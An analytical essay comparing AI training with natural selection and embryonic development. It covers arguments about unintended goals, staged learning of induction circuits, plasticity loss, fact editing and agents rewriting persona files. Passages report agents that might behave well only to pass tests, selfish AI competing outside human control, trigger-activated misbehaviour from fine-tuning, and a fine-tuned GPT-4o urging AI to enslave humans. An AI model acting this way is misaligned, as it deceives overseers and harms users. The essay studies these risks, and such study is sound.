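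These are good reasons not to rely on kindness appearing by itself, though Yudkowsky and Soares present their account of human empathy as a guess. But the difference in capacity also weakens the warning from evolution. Human ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that selection could have turned into a motive, whereas a language model can learn from text what its developers want. The model can learn this without wanting it too, just as it can predict what drunk people will say without being drunk, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out. Still, training could turn the model's knowledge of the intended goal into a motive.

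### Whether selection aimed at fitness

Sotala rejects the premise that evolution optimised humans for genetic fitness. In Sotala's view, selection favours particular traits, and fitness measures how strongly it favours them. Suppose that a breeder who likes pale moths has 100 of them: 36 with two copies of a "light" gene variant, 48 with one light and one dark copy, and 16 with two dark copies. The breeder lets all 36 of the light moths breed, but only 36 of the intermediate ones and 8 of the dark ones. If each breeding moth contributes 100 copies to the next generation, the numbers are:

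| Variant | Copies before | Copies after | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 120 | 5,400 | 45 |
| Dark | 80 | 2,600 | 32.5 |

The breeder selected for pale moths, not for fitness, and the light variant's higher fitness is a result of that choice. If the breeder had preferred dark moths, the dark variant would have had the higher fitness. Selection reversed in this way among wild peppered moths in England. Dark moths became common when soot blackened the cities, and pale ones returned when the air became cleaner. Developers, by contrast, can keep the same criterion throughout training, so Sotala expects AI systems to be more likely than humans to do what they were selected to do.

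This is a fair correction, and it makes it unsurprising that humans don't pursue fitness as such. But developers still have a problem, because a process that rewards whatever raises a score may favour traits that nobody had in mind. People who rate a model's answers may prefer flattery, for example, and training on their ratings would then select for it. Developers also change the criterion during training. Olmo 3, for example, was first trained to predict text and finally to earn high scores.

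### Whether humans abandoned what selection favoured

Sotala also doubts that contraception shows a break with the past. People have always limited their families, sometimes by infanticide or neglect. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, tend to have fewer than farmers, who can use them as workers. Sotala therefore thinks that evolution gave humans a way of weighing children against other things, and that people still use it. Most people still want to have sex, have children and protect them, all of which selection favoured.

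Sotala is disputing Yudkowsky's earlier claim that human behaviour continued to serve reproduction well after farming began, until contraception and other technology arrived too quickly for selection to respond. *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, extends this argument. Its pessimist observes that parents now have many ways to make their children happy that do nothing to spread their genes, and that if people could one day move their minds onto computers, they would have no reason to keep their DNA.

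Both descriptions of humans can be true, since people may keep their evolved desires while those desires become less effective at spreading genes. Which one matters for AI depends on what developers intend. The human case is mildly encouraging if they want a model to keep behaving as it did in training, but it is a warning if they want the model to serve a purpose that training only approximated. Developers of general assistants and agents usually want the second, because training can't cover every situation in which people will use these systems.

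### Whether learning in a lifetime is the better comparison

Many critics object to comparing training to natural selection. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes likens the genome to a system's code and training to what a person learns in a lifetime. Quintin Pope reaches a similar view in two essays. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), Pope argues that the gap between human values and genetic fitness is weak evidence of how far an AI system's values will differ from its developers'.

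The second essay concerns a predicted "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in AI abilities that would leave safety methods behind. Human abilities made such a leap when culture began to accumulate. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the human leap to the strange way evolution uses learning. At a conservative estimate of two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Natural selection then takes one step, and death erases nearly everything the brain has learned. Once people could pass on even a ten-thousandth of it through culture, knowledge grew about 100,000 times faster than it could through biological evolution.

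Pope argues that to repeat this, a developer would have to create a learner inside the training process whose objective left out human values, give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. Pope doesn't think any sane developer would do so, and compares the evolutionary argument to a warning that all cars may explode because one company used landmines as hubcaps and its cars exploded. Pope allows that AI progress could speed up suddenly by other routes, such as AI systems doing AI research.

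Pope's explanation is a strong objection to using human history to predict a sudden leap, but a weaker reason to dismiss unintended goals. Those can arise without a billionfold imbalance, as long as several different motives would have produced the same good results in training. Learning within a lifetime is not wholly reassuring either. As Yudkowsky and Soares note, people differ a great deal in their values, and an engineer who wanted one particular set of values would find such variation worrying.

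The amount of feedback is a more important difference. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* says that evolution selected only for genes that spread, so strange drives could arise as long as they worked. Pretraining specifies billions of expected outputs, which leaves much less room for strange solutions. The pessimist answers that developers then apply reinforcement learning, which often scores only the result. The optimist thinks a small amount of reinforcement learning is safe, particularly when developers penalise the model for moving far from its pretrained behaviour. That defence weakens as developers use more reinforcement learning, as the developers of Olmo 3 did when they ran it for another three weeks.

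### Breeding, domestication and competition

Training resembles selective breeding more than natural selection in one respect, because developers choose the data and the scoring, much as breeders choose which animals reproduce. Breeders have produced loyal dogs and docile livestock, but they depend on existing variation. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* doubts that anyone could breed an animal to speak perfect English.

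Selective breeding can also produce unwanted behaviour. When breeders selected the chickens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got aggressive birds that made their neighbours less productive. When experimenters selected insects for small subpopulations, the insects began eating larvae instead of breeding less. In both cases, the chosen measure rewarded the unwanted behaviour. These results can be read optimistically, as ones that careful designers could have foreseen, or pessimistically, as evidence that solutions found by selection tend to be surprising. AI developers should probably examine what a score rewards as closely as the score itself.

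A separate argument applies evolution to competition among AI systems. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring inherit the differences. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems meet these conditions, and that competition will therefore favour selfish, power-seeking systems. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that dog breeding meets the conditions too, yet many breeds are meek and obedient. They think Hendrycks moves from a broad sense of natural selection, which includes breeding, to a narrow one in which nobody directs the process.

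Boudry and Friederich follow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in treating Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. AI development is a marginal case, because engineers copy ideas between unrelated systems, make large changes at once and choose with some foresight. Boudry and Friederich call this domestication, meaning that humans control reproduction. Domestication doesn't make a system safe. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill.

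Commercial competition need not favour selfishness. Flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers cared about accidents and regulators set standards. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many more uses and its workings are hard to understand. They compare AI developers to farmers who bred potatoes before modern genetics and sometimes ended up with poisonous new varieties.

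Selfish traits would have a clear advantage if AI systems "went feral", meaning they copied themselves without human control, varied, and competed for computing time and money over many generations. Copying alone would not be enough, because selection requires variation. Boudry and Friederich suggest that even then, intelligent systems might plan their own development rather than leave it to blind selection.

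Boudry and Friederich's case depends on people being able to see what they are selecting. They quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". A breeder can see that a dog bites, but a developer may not be able to see why a model behaves well. They accept that a selfish system might hide its motives, but answer that this assumes selfishness has already arisen. That is a good answer to Hendrycks, whose theory is meant to explain how selfishness arises, but it doesn't help if ordinary training can produce unintended motives without any competition between systems.

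### The version that survives

A modest version of the argument passes the five questions set out earlier. Its conclusion is that good results in training are not enough to show what a system will pursue in new circumstances.

In the analogy with evolution, the training score corresponds to reproductive success, and whatever guides the model's choices corresponds to human desires. The analogy suggests that a model could learn a motive other than the intended one, because a process that responds only to results can't distinguish between two motives that have always led to the same results. This also applies to gradient descent. It reaches every weight, but it follows the slope of the loss, and two networks that give identical outputs on all the training data have identical losses. Richer feedback and more varied data rule out some motives, but they don't guarantee that only the intended one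 remains.

The same differences are critical to the stronger conclusion that trained systems will probably have goals far from those their makers intended. How likely this is depends on how many unintended motives still fit the data and which of them training tends to produce. Human evolution is a single case with very sparse feedback and no one correcting the result, so we can't estimate those probabilities from it.

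The fifth question is whether anyone has measured the conclusion in AI, and some direct evidence exists. In the subliminal learning experiments, models acquired a preference for owls from lists of numbers that never mentioned them. Some evidence also points the other way. *The Standard Analogy* cites a network trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Researchers examined the network's internal workings and found that it had learned a genuine method for modular addition. The dialogue also mentions image classifiers that did well on natural photographs but gave nonsensical answers to images designed to fool them, and improved after training on such images.

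Experiments could replace much of the analogy by measuring how often unintended goals arise. Suppose researchers train 100 agents to reach the exit in a set of mazes where a green lamp always stands beside the exit. They then move the lamp and count how many agents go to it instead of the exit. They could repeat the training with the lamp elsewhere in 1 per cent of the mazes, then in 10 per cent, to learn how much varied data it takes to remove the mistake. They could also compare agents that receive feedback at every step with agents that receive it only at the end.

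Such tests are harder to interpret if a system can recognise them. Boudry and Friederich note that an agent that understands how people are selecting it could behave well in order to pass. For such agents, researchers would also need evidence from inside the network, as in the arithmetic case, where they could check the method as well as the answers.

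## Training as development

A network changes within a single training run, much as an embryo develops within a single life, whereas evolution changes populations. Jeong compares a network with random weights to a fertilised egg, and training to the process that turns the egg into an organism with specialised parts. If the comparison holds, abilities should form in a regular order and the effects of early events should be hard to undo. Researchers have tested both ideas on AI models.

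### From egg to committed cells

Erden explains in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) that an embryo begins as one cell, whose genome encodes processes that cells carry out. Much of development depends on local signals. A developing limb at first contains only the precursors of bone and of the inner skin, and the other tissues form around them in response to their signals. A mutation that reshapes the skeleton therefore doesn't require matching mutations in every surrounding tissue. Some genes also control when and where others are active. In one experiment, changing the control of eye development caused fruit flies to grow fairly complete eyes on their wings.

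Cells become more committed to one type as an embryo grows. The biologist Conrad Waddington pictured this as a ball, the cell, rolling down a landscape of branching valleys. At each fork the ball enters one valley, and each valley ends at a particular cell type, such as nerve or liver. A ball pushed partway up the side of a valley rolls back and continues downhill. Waddington called this resistance to disturbance canalisation. *Evolution of robust cell differentiation under epigenetic feedback* (2025) models one way canalisation could arise, in which gene activity is chaotic at first and slow chemical changes to the genes then settle it into a stable state.

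An embryo's development can be pictured as many cells rolling downhill into different valleys, which stand for different tissues. Gradient descent also moves downhill, on a surface whose height is the loss, but it moves only one thing, the whole network. The closest match to a specialised tissue is a part of the network that takes on a particular job.

### Five stages in a small language model

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces how such parts formed in a language model with about 3 million weights. The model had two layers, each with eight attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one.

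During training, some pairs of attention heads form an induction circuit, which continues repeated text. If "Conrad Waddington" has appeared once and "Conrad" appears again, the circuit predicts "Waddington". A head in the first layer adds a record of the previous token to each token. A head in the second layer uses these records to find what followed "Conrad" last time, and copies it.

Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages by the shape of the loss surface rather than by behaviour. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the local minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) falls roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. For a single weight w with loss w², the loss stays below ε while w is between −√ε and √ε, a range of 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. With loss w⁴, the range is twice the fourth root of ε, so λ = 1/4. A lower λ means that more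 changes to the weights barely affect the loss, so the model is in effect simpler. They placed the stage boundaries where λ briefly levelled off.

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned to predict each token from the one before it |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use word order |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that look at the previous token formed |
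| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and completed the circuit |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

The match between λ and behaviour is good evidence that the boundaries reflect real changes in the model, though the researchers looked for matching changes after drawing the boundaries and found none for the last two thirds of training. The boundaries can also hide earlier preparation, since the heads that later formed the circuit began to work together in the second stage, before this measurably affected the model's output. Other runs of the same model gave similar divisions, but Hoogland and colleagues don't claim that all language models pass through these stages, or that changes in λ cause them.

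At least one of the changes is widespread. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a 2022 study by Catherine Olsson and colleagues of 34 models. Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, when induction heads formed. Before the change, the models' loss was less than 0.15 lower late in a text than early in it. Afterwards it was about 0.4 lower, which means that the models had become much better at using earlier text.

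A sudden improvement does not always mark a developmental stage. Suppose a task requires ten correct steps and a model's accuracy on each step rises gradually from 80 to 95 per cent. Its chance of completing the task jumps from 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11 per cent to 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 per cent. The evidence on induction heads avoids this problem because it is based on loss, which reflects partial improvement.

### The "rainbow serpent"

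Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, returned to the 3-million-weight model with a method from embryology. Biologists measure the activity of many genes in each cell and plot similar cells close together. Wang and colleagues treated each token in its context as a cell and measured its relation to each of the 16 heads. They made small random changes to a head's weights and recorded how the token's probability shifted under the changes that harmed the model overall. The head had been helping to predict the token if these changes made it less probable, and suppressing it if they made it more probable.

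This gave 16 numbers for each of 260,000 tokens. UMAP, a program that flattens long lists of numbers into a picture while keeping similar items close together, arranged the tokens into a long, thin shape. When the researchers coloured the tokens by type, the shape looked like a striped snake, and they named it the "rainbow serpent".

The snake's body thickened between steps 9,000 and 17,500, as the induction circuit formed and repeated text separated from other tokens. A "spacing fin" also appeared, made up of spaces that followed other spaces. Tokens further along the fin tended to have more spaces before them, which suggests that the model had learned to count spaces. Nobody had noticed this before, and Wang and colleagues don't yet know how the counting works. The fin may be prominent partly because the tokeniser leaves many spaces as separate tokens.

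The language of body axes comes mostly from how the data are plotted. The "head-to-tail" axis is the first principal component, the direction in which the 16 numbers vary most, and the "back-to-belly" axis is the second. Any data of this kind has both components. In the finished model, the first accounted for 95.2 per cent of the variance and the second for 2.6 per cent. The fin disappears in a plot of the first three components, so the information that sets it apart lies in the 1.6 per cent of the variance that those three leave out. Wang and colleagues guarded against artefacts by redrawing the UMAP picture with many settings and ignoring any feature that did not appear every time. But an axis in the picture does nothing in the model, whereas in a fruit-fly egg a protein concentrated at one end causes the head to form there, and a larva without that protein has no head.

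Four models that started with different random weights and saw the data in different orders produced similar snakes. All had a fin, although in two of them it broke away from the body and later rejoined it. Different heads completed the induction circuit in different runs, which isn't surprising because the heads in a layer are interchangeable before training. The models had the same design and learned from the same kinds of text, which probably explains the shared pattern, much as shared genes and conditions make embryos alike.

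### Whether training resists disturbance

A more direct test of canalisation is to disturb a network and see whether it returns to its path. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a partly trained network, changed the copy slightly, and gave both versions identical further training. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to make the two end up as clearly different networks, but the same change had no such effect later.

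One measure of the difference was the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises along the straight line between two sets of weights. If both networks have a loss of 0.2 but averaging their weights gives a network with a loss of 1.4, the barrier is at least 1.2. A high barrier also means merging the two networks by averaging would work badly.

This agrees with Waddington's picture, in which the path becomes more stable with time. But both versions reached similar performance, so the early disturbance changed which solution the network found but not how well it worked. Together with the four similar snakes, this suggests that training is canalised in its broad results but not in its exact weights. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than random ones, although in some cases more pretraining made language models less stable.

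### Critical periods

Some abilities in animals and people depend on experience at a certain age. People find it harder to learn a second language after early childhood. Young children who stop hearing their first language often lose it, while people who stop hearing it later usually keep it. Biologists disagree about whether the brain becomes less flexible because it matures on a fixed schedule or because of learning itself.

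Language models can help separate these explanations because they learn but have no built-in maturation schedule. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) trained models on pairs of languages and varied when the second one began. Starting it later did not produce a critical period, so learning alone doesn't always cause one. This is consistent with an innate cause in people. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) objects that infants first encounter language as speech, which text models can't fully represent.

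*Lost but not erased* (2026) used speech models to study a different effect. Children adopted from abroad may forget their first language but still show lasting effects of having heard it. The models reproduced such effects even though their capacity to change stayed constant, so a biological decline in that capacity isn't necessary to explain them. The paper concludes that experience should be the default explanation, and that anyone proposing a biological one should show that the effect is larger than learning alone would produce. It acknowledges testing a limited range of model sizes, amounts of data and languages. The two findings are compatible, since early experience can have lasting effects without making later learning harder.

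### Losing the ability to learn

Very long training can make it harder for a network to learn new things. This loss of plasticity differs from forgetting, in which a network loses what it already knew. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) tested for loss of plasticity in models with 5 million to 314 million weights. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle with fresh text. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

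In the larger models, the first few cycles made Vietnamese slightly easier to learn. Eventually, however, every model began to learn it more slowly. The decline started after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in a model with 83 million weights. The number of 5-billion-token blocks before it started, T, depended on the number of weights, P:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P⁰·⁸²⁷

Doubling the size of a model therefore allows only about 77 per cent more training before the decline. For a model with a billion weights, the formula predicts a decline after 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This is close to the result in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), where billion-weight models responded less well to fine-tuning after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining. For 32 billion weights, the size of the larger Olmo 3 model, the formula gives about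 32 trillion tokens, nearly six times as many as that model was pretrained on. This estimate is very uncertain, because the model is 100 times larger than any that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested.

The three smallest models also lost plasticity when the training text mixed all eight languages throughout, so abrupt changes of language were not the only cause. The researchers found several possible causes inside the networks, but none explained every case. In one model, more than 95 per cent of the units in one layer had become nearly inactive. But the 12-million-weight model kept losing plasticity without a continuing rise in inactive units.

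All this supports a weak version of the developmental comparison, in which a network's history affects how easily it can change. It doesn't support the idea of a fixed window, because the decline in this ability depends on the amount of training and the size of the model. Developers can create something closer to a scheduled window by gradually lowering the learning rate at a pace they choose.

### Where the comparison with embryos fails

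An embryo grows as it develops, but an ordinary language model doesn't grow during training. All 32 billion weights of the larger Olmo 3 model existed before its first update, and training only changed their values. Some experimental networks do grow during training.

Embryonic development and training also rely on different signals. An embryonic cell responds largely to its surroundings, and nothing compares the finished body with a correct one and adjusts each cell to match. Training compares the model's output with text that people supply as correct, and gradient descent adjusts every weight to reduce the error.

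A network also does not maintain itself. In the 1890s, the biologist Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of sea urchin embryos and found that each could develop into a complete, smaller larva. If a developer deletes half of a network's weights, the remaining half does not replace them. More training may restore the lost abilities, but the developer has to provide it.

These differences don't weaken the evidence for stages, since a regular order can arise wherever one ability depends on another. They matter more for the conclusion that early mistakes are permanent. Unlike a doctor treating a child, a developer who suspects that a fault arose early can reload a checkpoint from before it and rerun the next stage with different data, though this may be expensive.

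### Jeong's layered weights

Jeong proposes splitting a model's weights into three layers (the Layered Core Hypothesis), which would give networks some of the commitment that cells have. The stable layer would hold safety principles and basic abilities. Jeong compares it to the HOX genes, which set out an animal's body plan and have changed little over hundreds of millions of years. The specialised layer corresponds to the genes active in a particular tissue, and the layer that keeps changing during use corresponds to synapses.

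The aim is to stop fine-tuning for one purpose from damaging something else. In Jeong's example, Gemma 2 2B learned to recall a fact correctly after training to follow instructions, but then produced formatting marks instead of the answer in 8 of 24 tests that disturbed its internal workings. Jeong argues that storing facts and formatting habits in separate layers would make this kind of interference "structurally impossible".

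The biological case for keeping a model's basic abilities in separate layers is weaker than it first appears. HOX genes are in the same DNA as other genes, and they mutate too. Selection has kept them similar across species because embryos with harmful changes to them tend to die. The equivalent for AI is to test a model after each round of training and reject it if its basic abilities have declined, which doesn't require separate layers.

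Developers also already have a partial version of the design. The adapter method LoRA leaves an original matrix of weights W unchanged and trains two small matrices, A and B, beside it. For an input x, the output is

Wx + BAx

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the adapter BA has rank 8, W contains about 16.8 million weights and the adapter only 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, but while it is in place it can interfere with W's output. If W multiplies some input by 3 and BA multiplies it by −2, the combined output is the input itself, even though W has not changed. The same problem would arise in Jeong's layers wherever they contribute to the same output, so storing them separately does not by itself prevent interference.

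Jeong correctly points out that LoRA is designed for efficient fine-tuning and has no three-level hierarchy, and that mixture-of-experts models divide up computation without separating basic abilities from specialised ones. But a developer could freeze some of a mixture's experts and train new ones, which would closely resemble Jeong's stable and specialised layers. To test the hypothesis fairly, researchers could teach the same new skill to a layered model, a model with an adapter and a mixture with frozen experts, then measure which earlier abilities each had lost. Nobody has yet built the layered model. If it did no better than the others, the extra structure would have no clear benefit.

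### Whether machine learning needs developmental biology

*Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) calls for a more thorough redesign. It starts from the Modern Synthesis, the twentieth-century theory that combined Darwinian selection with genetics. That theory explained how gene frequencies change but left out how genes build bodies. The paper argues that it therefore couldn't explain why bodies have reusable, modular parts or why complex forms evolved at an accelerating rate. Later research on development helped fill these gaps.

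Erden and Faltings argue that machine learning has similar limits because it makes similar assumptions. It adjusts a large, unstructured set of numbers in small steps, so new learning destroys old learning, existing knowledge helps little with new tasks, and people can't understand the result.

This argument has a problem: it compares a theory with a technology. Organisms had modular bodies whether or not the Modern Synthesis explained them. Similarly, a network may develop structure that its designers did not plan, such as the induction circuit. Existing knowledge also helps more than the argument implies. According to Kendiukhov, models absorb new facts much more efficiently when the facts relate to concepts they have already learned. The complaint about forgetting is better founded.

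Erden and Faltings also offer an explanation for forgetting. They see the random starting weights as a pool of variation from which gradient descent selects useful patterns. Embryos and immune systems repeatedly produce new variation, but ordinary training has no way to add more without disturbing what the network has learned. If this is right, giving some units fresh random weights should help a network keep learning. Several methods do this with inactive units. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues list these methods as possible remedies for lost plasticity but did not test them.

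One of two designs that apply the biological principles imitates gene regulation. Suppose that two inputs are each +1 or −1, and the output should be +1 if they differ and −1 if they match. The output should then equal the second input when the first is −1, and the opposite of the second input when the first is +1. These two cases pull the weight on the second input in opposite directions, so the average gradient is zero and learning stops. The design then adds a node that multiplies the second input's signal by a factor that the first input controls. The factor starts at 1, so the output doesn't change immediately, but it can become negative when the first input is +1, which removes the conflict and lets learning continue.

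An ordinary network with enough units can also solve this problem, so the advantage would be a smaller network that grows only where needed. Erden and Faltings prove that learning continues until the conflicting gradients have no correlation with any product of the available inputs. They suspect, but have not proved, that this leads to the best possible solution.

The other design learns by making too many connections and then removing some, as a developing brain does with synapses. Suppose a doorbell rings when someone presses the button while the hall light is on. The system records both as conditions for ringing. When the bell later rings with the light off, the system removes the light as a condition. The new rule still fits the first observation, because someone had pressed the button then too. Erden and Faltings prove that such changes never alter a unit's response to past cases, except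 in one step, when the unit first records what prevents an event.

This protection against forgetting also makes errors in the data hard to undo. If a fault makes the bell ring while the light is on but nobody is pressing the button, the unit drops the button as a condition and can't add it back. Another unit could learn the exception, but a system that treats every observation as reliable may need many such repairs. The design also works with discrete states rather than continuous values. Erden and Faltings report experiments on both designs in separate papers, but a fair comparison with gradient descent would have to include data as noisy as ordinary text.

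## Speed, directness and precision of change

Developers change a model by training it, but an agent in use can also change itself by editing the files that hold its instructions. Jeong names three differences between this and the ways in which organisms alter themselves and their surroundings:

- **Directness:** genes act on the world through a chain of RNA, proteins and chemical reactions, while an agent writes to its files with no steps in between.
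- **Speed:** organisms reshape their environments over generations, while an agent edits a file within milliseconds.
- **Specificity:** mutations are largely random, while an agent chooses which passage to edit and what to put there.

Jeong concludes that changes that would take evolutionary time in biology can happen within days in AI. But each comparison is between a genetic or evolutionary process and an edit to a text file. The file is part of the agent's shell, and editing it does not change the agent's weights.

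### Files, notes and genes

The closest human equivalent to such an edit is rewriting one's notes or resolving to change a habit. This takes seconds rather than generations, involves no mutation, and lets the person choose exactly what to change. By this comparison, the AI edit is no more specific, but it is still faster, taking milliseconds.

The difference in directness is also smaller than it looks. To edit a file, the network must produce a command token by token, and other software must carry it out. The new text affects behaviour only when the model reads it. According to OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide*, the platform inserts the persona file into normal sessions, so the edit works as an instruction. A person who writes a note and reads it the next morning goes through similar steps.

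Jeong's claim about speed also confuses an action with its evolutionary consequences. A beaver can dam a stream in days or weeks, but beavers better suited to living in ponds take many generations to evolve.

Jeong names the gene-editing system CRISPR as the closest biological analogy for specificity, but objects that someone outside the organism has to design its guide molecule. That is true in the laboratory, but bacteria, in which CRISPR evolved, make their own guides from fragments of viral DNA they have stored in their genomes.

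An AI agent depends on its notes more than a person does, because it starts each session with only its weights and its files. Someone who loses a diary still remembers most of what was in it. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page by the research group Bau Lab, states, "If it's not in a file, it didn't happen." Rewriting a persona file can therefore replace the old persona more completely than rewriting a diary changes its owner.

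Jeong also sorts the parts of a shell by how freely the agent can change them and how long the changes last. This classification is more useful than the comparison with genes. An OpenClaw agent can edit SOUL.md freely but must notify its user when it changes AGENTS.md. Changes to a subagent's temporary instructions disappear when its task ends, while changes to SOUL.md persist across sessions. Changes that are both unrestricted and lasting can accumulate.

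### Timescales for comparable changes

The table pairs each biological process with the AI process that most nearly does the same job.

| Kind of change | Living things | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Building the whole system | Human embryo: about 38 weeks to birth | Olmo 3's pretraining and follow-up stages: about 47 days |
| Learning from experience | Synapses: strengthen after seconds of activity | Fine-tuning: hours for a small job, about 9 days for Olmo 3's reasoning model |
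| Editing one chosen item | Personalised gene-editing treatment: about six months | Weight edit of one fact: seconds to minutes |
| Changing an outside record | Written note: seconds | Persona file: milliseconds |
| Inherited mutation and selection | About 27 years per human generation, and usually many generations to spread | No close counterpart within one model |

The figure for generations comes from the geneticist Richard Wang and colleagues, who estimated in 2023 that human generations averaged 26.9 years over the past 250,000 years. The figure for synapses comes from Timothy Bliss and Terje Lømo, who reported in 1973 that a few seconds of rapid stimulation strengthened connections in rabbits' brains for hours.

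People can learn some things faster than AI models can. A person can learn a new colleague's name from one introduction, while fine-tuning a model usually takes many examples and hours of computing. A model can use a new name immediately if the name appears in its input text, but that is closer to reading a note than to learning.

The gene-editing case shows how much the figures depend on which steps they include. In 2025 Kiran Musunuru, Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas and colleagues in Philadelphia reported treating a baby whose liver could not properly clear ammonia because of a fault in the CPS1 gene. They designed an editor to correct one letter of the baby's DNA, tested it in animals, had it manufactured and obtained permission to use it, all in about six months. The chemical change inside a cell takes far less time. The seconds listed for a weight edit cover only the computation, not testing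 of the edited model.

### Four quantities behind "speed"

When people say that AI changes quickly, they may mean that each change takes little time, that each change is large, that the effects of each change appear soon, or that many changes happen before anyone checks. These quantities can vary independently.

During Olmo 3's pretraining, a round of updates took about six seconds and changed each weight only slightly. Together, the rounds produced a complete model, but nobody depended on it during pretraining. Editing a persona file takes milliseconds and may change one sentence, but the agent that uses it may already be handling someone's email.

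The size of a change to a file or to the weights is also a poor guide to the size of its effect. In Agora-12, a new persona alone sharply cut Mistral's survival rate.

The effects of a fast change can also appear long afterward. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, found that fine-tuning can produce a model that misbehaves only when the user's message contains a particular trigger, such as a certain word. The fault stays hidden until someone uses the trigger, which may not happen for a year.

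For safety, the number of changes between checks is often the most important of the four. Suppose each change has a 2 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault, independently of the others. After 14 unchecked changes, the chance of at least one fault is

1 − 0.98¹⁴ ≈ 25 per cent

The result is the same whether the 14 changes take a second or a century.

### Editing one fact

A change to a model can be fast without being precise. Engineers can set any weight to any value, but this doesn't guarantee that they can correct one fault and leave everything else alone. In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced ROME, an influential attempt to edit single facts without changing anything else.

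"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" first tests where a model retrieves a fact. It gives the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", adds noise to the internal activity for the subject's name so that the model no longer predicts "Seattle", and then restores the original activity one piece at a time. Restoring certain middle layers at the last token of the name was especially effective at recovering the answer.

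ROME treats a weight matrix W in one of these layers as a lookup table. A list of numbers k, the key, represents the subject, and the product Wk represents what the model recalls about it. To make the model recall v instead, the simplest version of the edit is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. For any other key j, however, the output changes by

(v − Wk) × (k·j) / (k·k)

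If the edited subject has key k = (1, 0) and another subject has key j = (0.6, 0.8), the other subject receives 60 per cent of the change. An edit leaves the other subject unchanged only if the two keys are at right angles. ROME's actual formula accounts for which keys are common, which reduces the interference but does not remove it.

Later methods, such as AlphaEdit, protect a chosen set of other keys. In this example, an engineer can protect j by replacing kᵀ/(k·k) in the formula with (1, −0.75). The output for k is still v, and the output for j no longer changes. But the output for a third key, (0, 1), which the original edit did not affect, now changes by −0.75 times the change in the output for k. Real networks have thousands of dimensions, which gives them much more room to avoid such conflicts, but they also store far more facts.

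MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues published in 2023, spreads its changes over several layers and can edit thousands of facts at once. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) tests how side effects add up over many edits. It makes 100 edits to a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, in three different orders, without restoring the original weights between edits. Along the way, it checks whether earlier edits still hold and whether the model's general performance has fallen. For single edits, it also checks whether the model can still use the same words in other contexts and how far its predictions on random text have shifted.

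Recent work treats such damage as an ongoing problem. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) addresses how models break down after a long series of edits, and *REPAIR* (2025) warns of harmful spillovers from successive updates.

An edit can also change too little. If an engineer edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model should also say that visitors to the tower need to travel to Italy. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) addresses such consequences. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) warns that a model may apply an edited fact too widely or give inconsistent answers when updates conflict. A precise edit therefore has to change everything that follows from the new fact and nothing else, but the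 weights don't contain a list of what follows from it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-measured off-target effects come from fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer was code with an unexplained security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful ones that its developers did not intend, to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The model said that AI should enslave humans, for example, and suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of their husband. On a set of selected questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 after the same fine-tuning was about 50 per cent.

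Control experiments by Betley and colleagues help explain this effect. It did not appear when they trained the model on secure code, or on the same insecure code in cases where the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. They suggest that the effect depends on the intention the training examples imply, and that a model trained to slip flaws into code without saying so may be learning to act like someone who means harm.

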